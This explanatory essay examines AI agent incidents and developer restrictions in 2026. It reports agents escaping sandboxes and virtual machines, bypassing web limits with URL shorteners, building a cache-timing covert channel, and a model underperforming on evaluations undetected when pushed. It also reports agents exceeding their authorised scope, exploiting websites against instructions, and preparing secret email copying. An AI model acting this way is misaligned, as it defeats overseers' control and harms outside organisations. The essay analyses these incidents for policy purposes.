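A count of zero catastrophes contains very little information, but there are many smaller failures to study. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Marcus (2026), a critic of the companies, noted in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that most of the incidents had caused no known harm in the real world.

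These incidents show that agents often take the early steps of something that could become serious, but none of these steps had led to a catastrophe. Uncharted Territories' *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* considers reasons for both more and less concern after the July attack. The first reason it gives for greater concern is that pessimists had predicted an AI would try to escape a sandbox. But eight months before agents broke into another company to pass a test, Barnett and colleagues had also named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks.

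Near-misses can help break the tie in the worked example. If the risk is low and stays low, failures should become rarer or milder as developers correct them. If models are gradually approaching a threshold, failures should become more serious as the models improve. Someone who thought a year like 2026 was twice as likely under the second account should move from even odds to two to one in its favor. A model that behaves perfectly until it can defeat attempts to control it would produce neither pattern. The many clumsy failures of 2026 are mild evidence against that possibility, at least for current models.

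Near-misses are encouraging only if developers notice them and respond, as Christiano hoped when he defended giving weaker models more access. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company classed two of its incidents as critical but did not discover them until months later. A low count of near-misses may therefore mean that nobody was looking. OpenAI did catch a later one early enough. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The company suspected, but was not sure, that training meant to help models resist prompt injection had caused this.

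Repairs usually get more credit than they deserve. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright, who showed that it is more cautious to keep a failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. Engineers may instead want to forget the failure and start counting safe runs again. OpenAI's experience in July supports the cautious approach, since agents exploited its rebuilt package server within days.

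### Predictions that could fail

Each side could make its view testable by naming a date and a result that would count against it. They could start from the British tests, in which agents with open internet access took unauthorised action in ten of 122 attempts. An optimist could predict that the share will be below 2% if AISI repeats the tests under the same conditions with the best models of December 2028. A pessimist who expects gradual trouble could predict that it will be above 8%, or that by then at least one agent will have kept control of an outside company's computers for a month while people tried to remove it.

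A pessimist who expects models to hide their aims needs a different prediction, since good test results would fit that view too. The fairest one would state a level of ability, such as doing a month of an expert programmer's work without help, and how many years of wide deployment at that level without a catastrophe would change the pessimist's mind. The two sides should also agree beforehand on who decides whether AI caused an event. The Binance theft shows that AI's role can easily remain in doubt, even after the FBI has named the thieves.

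## Restrictions that stayed in place, and some that returned

While developers gave language models browsers, command lines and ways to pay, they kept restricting the models in other ways. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. In 2020 it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let customers use it only through an interface that the company could monitor and shut off. OpenAI used both methods, and several newer ones, when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

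### Why OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, includes a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

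Astra's most impressive score was 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. This was weak evidence because, as OpenAI acknowledged, Astra may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

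In tests led by experts, Astra also built an attack on a well-protected browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Developers confine agents with similar kinds of software, so this ability is relevant to boxing as well as to crime.

The public version of Astra will review code for security flaws, but it refuses nearly all requests for working attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of requests to write an attack proving that a flaw was exploitable. With a higher access level called Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For red-teaming, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. These differences reflect OpenAI's restrictions more than Astra's abilities. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of requests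 in a separate test that went well beyond ordinary defensive work.

OpenAI gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity. Each user must also turn on stronger account security or go back to ordinary access. OpenAI restricts access for organisations and countries it considers high-risk and continues to monitor the people it approves.

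### Mythos and Argon

OpenAI was partly following Anthropic. MacRumors' *OpenAI's New Daybreak Platform Uses GPT-5.5 to Find Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes Daybreak, which began in May, as an answer to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Through Glasswing, Anthropic had let selected organisations use its Mythos model to find flaws in their software, without releasing it to the general public.

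Google also restricted access to all of Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vetted organisations through its Fairwind Program, let only approved teams use the model and prohibited them from sharing or reselling access. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the product, said that starting with restricted access gave Google more confidence and quickly gave defenders a model trained for cyber defence, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*.

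Two weeks later Google opened Argon to developers and businesses that pay for its API, and to subscribers on its Pro and Ultra plans. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that people with free accounts still could not use it. Excluding free accounts probably has little to do with safety, because payment doesn't show what a customer intends to do with the model.

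The three releases differ mainly in what an ordinary customer gets. Only customers Anthropic had selected could get Mythos through Glasswing, while OpenAI's customers can use Astra for almost anything except certain topics. Google's customers only had to wait two weeks and pay. Google may still limit access to some of Argon's abilities, since Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September all three companies kept the most cyber-capable configurations of their models behind separate access tiers.

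### What the restrictions do and cost

Staged release is meant to give defenders a head start. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, for example, is intended to give governments, hospitals and telecommunications companies time to strengthen their systems before new threats arrive. Everyone else has to wait, and Astra's staggered release annoyed enough customers that Altman apologised, according to TechRadar.

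The delay also helps only if defenders finish their repairs in time, and Argon's defenders had two weeks. In February 2026, programmers corrected an error in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, without knowing that the error created a security flaw. They didn't release a new version then, so people kept using the faulty one until OpenAI's agents found the flaw months later, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

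A request to test whether a flaw is exploitable may come from a system's owner or from a thief, and the wording can be identical, so OpenAI checks the identity of the person asking. Applying for approval takes time, and the checks exclude honest people who cannot document their work or who live in an ineligible country. They also make an approved person's account worth stealing, which is presumably why OpenAI requires stronger account security.

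For everyone else, OpenAI relies on refusals trained into the model and on classifiers, programs that sort text into safe and dangerous. One kind of classifier detects patterns in Astra's internal calculations as it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system holds back the output while a second program examines it. OpenAI concedes that a user could still assemble an attack from permitted requests spread across several sessions or accounts.

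SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, tested such safeguards on biology questions. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Another system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for harmful behavior that no user requested, and can pause or end a task if the agent seems to be exceeding its instructions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that false alarms may interrupt work unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the programming interface stops. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the version OpenAI uses internally adds about 20%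 to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Because the system runs alongside the agent, harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

Sandboxes and lists of approved sites limit what an agent can do, whatever its user asks for. They also prevent some useful work, such as installing a package from a blocked site. Agents can sometimes get around these restrictions. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes Claude models that used URL shorteners to bypass limits on their web access.

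Asking for confirmation before making a purchase or sending a message takes only a few seconds, but experience with Claude Code suggests that many people soon stop reading what they approve.

Most of these measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy could run the model without filters, identity checks or monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of Astra's saved versions as one protection, and the company also restricts outgoing traffic and looks for threats from its own staff. Keeping the weights private also limits honest outsiders, who cannot run the model on their own terms. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack, its investigators had to use a model they could download.

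### Models that anyone can download

Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filters and retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall it. An attacker whom Astra refuses can therefore use the best open model instead. The refusal still prevents some harm, but only to the extent that Astra would have been more useful than that model.

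Restricted models can also help unrestricted rivals improve. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies that use networks of fraudulent accounts to collect such answers in bulk. Anthropic says this lets them approach the abilities of the best models without building equally strong safeguards. It says Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, copied the cyber abilities of leading American models.

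Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut data collection by 90 to 99%. It has a commercial interest in the result, and its estimate may leave out collectors it has not detected. Even complete success would not stop other companies from developing the same abilities independently. Restrictions on the leading models therefore delay the spread of these abilities, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly open models catch up.

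### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, developers also restricted their own research. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped research in which its best models could run code or use tools with internet access, then let it resume case by case. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI tied its tighter safeguards to the attack and to early evidence of Astra's abilities. More pauses followed, and most had ended by late November.

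| Restriction | Made public | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 18 August | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 18 August | Ended on 28 August |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | 31 August | Training pause lasted several weeks; status of the evaluations unclear |
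| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models | September | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic: live internet access in internal evaluations | 9 October | No announced end |
| OpenAI: live internet access during frontier training | 23 October | Still in force on 18 November |

The September halt began after a model in training used a misconfigured address-lookup service to reach a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI does not plan to resume training that model.

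The halt lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It applied to OpenAI's internal work, and customers could still use Astra. On 29 September, two days before the halt ended, OpenAI added a section to Astra's safety report about dots, which Astra powers. The company was giving customers' agents more to do while its own researchers could not use its most capable models with tools.

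GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer giving up a product. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

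Anthropic announced its summer pauses in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It imposed a wider restriction in October, after investigators found Claude models exploiting flaws in real websites and submitting forms against instructions, outside the cybersecurity tests the company had first examined. Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. It says live access will remain restricted until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

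### Training in an offline copy of the web

*Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI uses sandboxes and virtual machines to separate each agent from the computer it runs on, and further barriers to separate the whole cluster from the internet. The models still have to learn to browse, so OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages and applications. Tegmark's fictional company and Russell's hypothetical oracle had much the same arrangement.

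This is still not an air gap, because OpenAI kept some outside connections for measurements, activity records and logins. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then had teams of its best cyber models look for ways out, and that they found weaknesses in almost all of those services. The agents also escaped from virtual machines. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws, and that the agents had found no route to the internet they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they found routes that were harder to exploit or to hide.

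The agents also rediscovered the covert channel that Lampson described in 1973. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, they sent messages between supposedly isolated machines by changing the contents of a processor's cache (its small store of recently used data) and timing how long the data took to load.

A real air gap would close more of these routes, but the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that researchers would then have to work at data centres around the world. He doubted the extra security would be worth it, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. Outside checks are also incomplete. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its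 product safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

### From isolating models to limiting their users

Developers have mostly replaced isolation with limits on users, actions and topics for the models they sell. Astra can browse the web, run code and sign in to accounts, and OpenAI tries to control who can ask for what and to stop actions that go wrong. Yampolskiy had earlier proposed limiting topics by asking a boxed AI only "safe" questions, but he wanted this in addition to the box.

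Isolation inside the laboratory, by contrast, has become stricter. OpenAI let WebGPT read live web pages during training in 2021 but no longer allows this for its most capable models. It says it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring while it is unsure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and product controls after release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. This is the closest OpenAI has come to the rising burden of proof that the WebGPT paper proposed, although the company still judges most of the evidence itself.

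Restrictions interfere with some uses more than others, which explains part of the difference. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation do not need the live internet, whereas an agent that orders groceries does. But the stricter security was still expensive and delayed research, and OpenAI adopted it only after its agents had attacked another company.

Releasing a model from isolation this way also depends on tests that predict its later behavior. In simulations based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Yet OpenAI had to hold back Astra's successor because it did not reliably stay within its limits. OpenAI also found that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. A model would need this ability to carry out what Bostrom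 called a treacherous turn, but Astra has shown it only when pushed.

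## What the record implies for proposals to restrict AI

Four current proposals would restrict AI earlier or more strictly than developers have done so far. One would replace agents with systems that only answer questions, another would ban superintelligence, a third would rely on companies' promises to pause, and the fourth would require a written safety argument before training. Like boxing, each would have developers give up something useful, so the history of boxing is relevant to whether they could work.

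### A scientist instead of an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world rather than act in it. One part would propose theories that fit the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A chemist might ask how likely a compound is to damage the liver, then decide for herself whether to test it.

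The difficulty is keeping such a system from acquiring goals of its own. A forecaster rewarded when its forecasts come true could learn to make them come true, so Bengio and colleagues suggest a training objective that does not depend on the system's interactions with the real world. Another option is to ask only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to a bank if nobody ever saw the forecast, so that the system gains nothing by frightening the bank's customers.

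Scientist AI has three proposed uses: doing scientific research, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping people build more intelligent systems safely. To check an agent, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the agent's next action would cause harm, and ordinary software would block the action if that chance was too high. This use is meant for a world in which companies sell agents. The research use is closer to the oracle that Russell recommended as a way to buy time.

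A user could also undo the restriction by writing a program, like Auto-GPT, that repeatedly queries Scientist AI for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then takes that action.

### Bans and caps on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Bengio and his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress, but neither bill has become law.

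A ban needs some way to tell when a developer is about to break it. Treaty proposals often limit the computing power used to train a model, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. Some would let state or international inspectors examine large training runs and pause any that looked dangerous.

A fixed limit on computing power weakens as training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would need 1,000 times the permitted amount today and better methods halve the requirement every year. The requirement would fall to the limit in about ten years, since 2^10 is 1,024. If it halved every eight months, this would take less than seven years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on training methods, which they could not monitor by counting chips.

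### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

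Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. The policy currently defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay if a careless rival is level or ahead.

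In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. A RAND report had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

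Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

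That conclusion goes too far. Anthropic had met the standard it had defined in detail, which included filters against chemical and biological weapons, and says it did so at reasonable cost. It withdrew a different commitment, its promise to pause, before it reached the levels where that promise looked hardest to keep. Pausing might have put the company behind its competitors.

The policy is also easy to revise. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect. Anthropic lists three further versions between April and late May 2026.

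### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues's *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) noted that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases and argued that they could help companies and governments manage frontier AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as showing that a system is acceptably safe to deploy.

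OpenAI wants to apply the method earlier, during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, says structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new levels of capability bring complexity that makes it hard to argue for safety as rigorously as in aviation.

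In the case of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a safety case for the evaluation would have had to claim that the agents could not reach the internet, and OpenAI would have had to show that they could not escape through the package server. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends attacking every service a model could access during training to look for weaknesses. Doing so might have exposed the server's flaws before the agents found them.

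Bu Shuqing's (卜淑情) *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI would approve a training run. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert by a deadline. If somebody discovers a flaw that could invalidate the argument, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all affected runs.

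By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing model releases. But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use by staff or customers, and no outside authority has made OpenAI follow them.

### Costs, defectors and outside checks

The table puts the same questions to each proposal.

| Proposal | Who bears the cost? | Does one defector undo it? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does it bind before customers depend on the capability? | How much usefulness does it give up? |
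|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI in place of agents | Developers and customers who forgo agents | Largely, because a rival can sell agents | Partly, by inspecting how developers train it | No, customers already use agents | A lot, though little if it only checks agents |
| Ban or cap on superintelligence | Leading developers, and people who would benefit from the technology | Yes, if the defector succeeds | Large computing sites, yes; better methods, hardly | Yes | Possibly an enormous amount, but nobody has it yet |
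| Company promise to pause | The company that pauses and its customers | Yes, by Anthropic's own reasoning | Poorly, when the company judges its own risk | It can, if it stops training | Little until the pause begins |
| Required safety case for training | The developer, in staff, computing and delay | No, as far as its own accidents are concerned | Partly, with access inside the company | Yes | Little, since the developer can still sell the model |

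Defectors weaken safety cases less than they weaken other proposals, because a developer that contains its own agents protects outsiders from those agents whatever its rivals do. That protection matters to many organisations. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

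The effect of a unilateral pause depends largely on how rivals respond. Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. As an illustration, if three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 4.0%. For the pause to increase the danger that year, the risk from each remaining developer would have to rise from 2% to above about 3%. That could happen over time if the company that paused had been making its rivals more careful, but it is a large effect to assume.

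Outsiders can check a company's claims only if it gives them access. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

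In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

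Governments could require such access, but few rules go that far. Tam reports in *United States*, a survey of frontier AI law from late November 2026, that Congress had not passed any of the proposals for mandatory audits, evaluations before release or shutdown mechanisms. The administration preferred voluntary measures, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

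Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) thought it was still unclear what they would do about AI. Some AI companies want more rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

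### Did restriction fail, or did nobody try it?

A pessimist can argue from the history of boxing that burdensome voluntary restrictions fail. WebGPT's developers knew the advice about isolation and connected their model anyway, and OpenAI later widened access mostly without meeting the rising burden of proof those developers had proposed. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Even the US military relaxed its complete ban on thumb drives after 15 months.

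The opposing argument is that nobody seriously tried to make developers box their models. No law required it, the 2017 Asilomar principles didn't mention it, and hardly anyone campaigned for it. The absence of boxing may therefore be a poor guide to whether developers would obey binding rules on AI, just as the number of drivers who wore seat belts voluntarily is a poor guide to how many would obey a seat belt law.

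This is a good objection to the pessimist's conclusion, but it doesn't explain why nobody campaigned. A campaign might have changed people's minds if they kept quiet because they thought boxing was hopeless, but it would probably have failed if the reason was that connected models were too useful to oppose.

Technologies that people did try to restrict provide a better test. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argued that people are too quick to assume that valuable technologies can't be held back. Her counterexamples included human cloning, the genetic modification of people, and geoengineering. She also questioned whether AI developers are in an ordinary arms race, since winning is worth little if the winner's own system kills everyone.

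Grace's examples show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works, because she looked for cases where it had worked. There may also have been little demand for some of the technologies. Human embryo gene editing deserves a closer look because someone broke the rules.

### The gene-edited babies

A child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. A 1997 European treaty prohibited such changes in the countries that ratified it, long before anyone could make them reliably. After CRISPR, a cheap editing tool, made them practical, the organisers of an international summit in December 2015 declared it irresponsible to try this in patients until scientists had resolved the safety problems and the public broadly agreed. The Future of Life Institute later attached much the same conditions to its proposed ban on superintelligence. Congress stopped the US drug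 regulator from considering applications for embryo-editing trials. Chinese guidelines prohibited the practice too, but without a specific criminal penalty.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime. Nobody is publicly known to have repeated the experiment in the following six years.

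The restriction on heritable gene editing held after He Jiankui broke it, but it was unusually easy to keep. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few need editing. No clinic had built a business on editing embryos when the rules appeared. His experiment affected three children and put no pressure on other countries to catch up. The public learned of it only after the first two were born, so the rules led to his punishment but didn't prevent the experiment. With AI, punishment would come too late if someone had already built a system nobody could control.

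Early genetic engineering is a closer parallel to boxing. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) required laboratories it funded to contain such work. Experiments that seemed more hazardous required stricter containment, up to sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. The NIH relaxed the rules over the next few years as the feared harms did not appear.

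Scientists accepted burdensome containment partly because the NIH paid for so much of their work. Frontier AI companies raise most of their own money, so a government would need to use the law instead. But the case shows that researchers will put up with such containment when somebody with authority requires it, and that a regulator can relax the requirement as evidence accumulates.

### Which proposals the record weakens

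Promises to pause have the worst record. A company decides for itself whether the danger is high enough to require a pause, can rewrite the promise, and has the most reason to rewrite it when a pause would be expensive. Companies sometimes pause without having promised to, as OpenAI did in September. But most pauses in 2026 followed incidents and lasted days or weeks, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

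Developers are also unlikely to voluntarily sell Scientist AI instead of agents, given that users wanted agents and both companies and hobbyists built them. But the history of today's language models cannot show whether a system trained differently would remain free of goals, so it does not refute the technical proposal. Using Scientist AI to check agents is more commercially promising than selling it in their place, since OpenAI already pays for systems that monitor its agents.

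A binding ban on superintelligence is mostly untested. It would apply to rivals and take effect before customers depended on the technology, so it would avoid two problems that undermined voluntary restriction. The record weakens the case for a ban that starts at a vaguely defined level of intelligence, because Anthropic found even its own, more specific thresholds hard to apply. The gene-editing case also provides only limited reassurance about a ban, because a single successful defector could do far more harm with a superintelligence than with gene editing.

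The breaches of 2026 strengthen the case for requiring safety arguments before training. They showed that an apparently isolated training or testing system can harm outsiders, and OpenAI has since found that it can train its models offline. The breaches also weaken the case for letting developers approve their own safety arguments. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping an evaluation whose agents had just taken control of a server. Letting employees file dissenting reports or veto decisions might help, but they would still work for the company.

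An outside authority would need power over models that are still in training or testing. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the July Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, and defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill would probably not have applied to that attack, which began inside a test and mostly involved a model OpenAI had not released.
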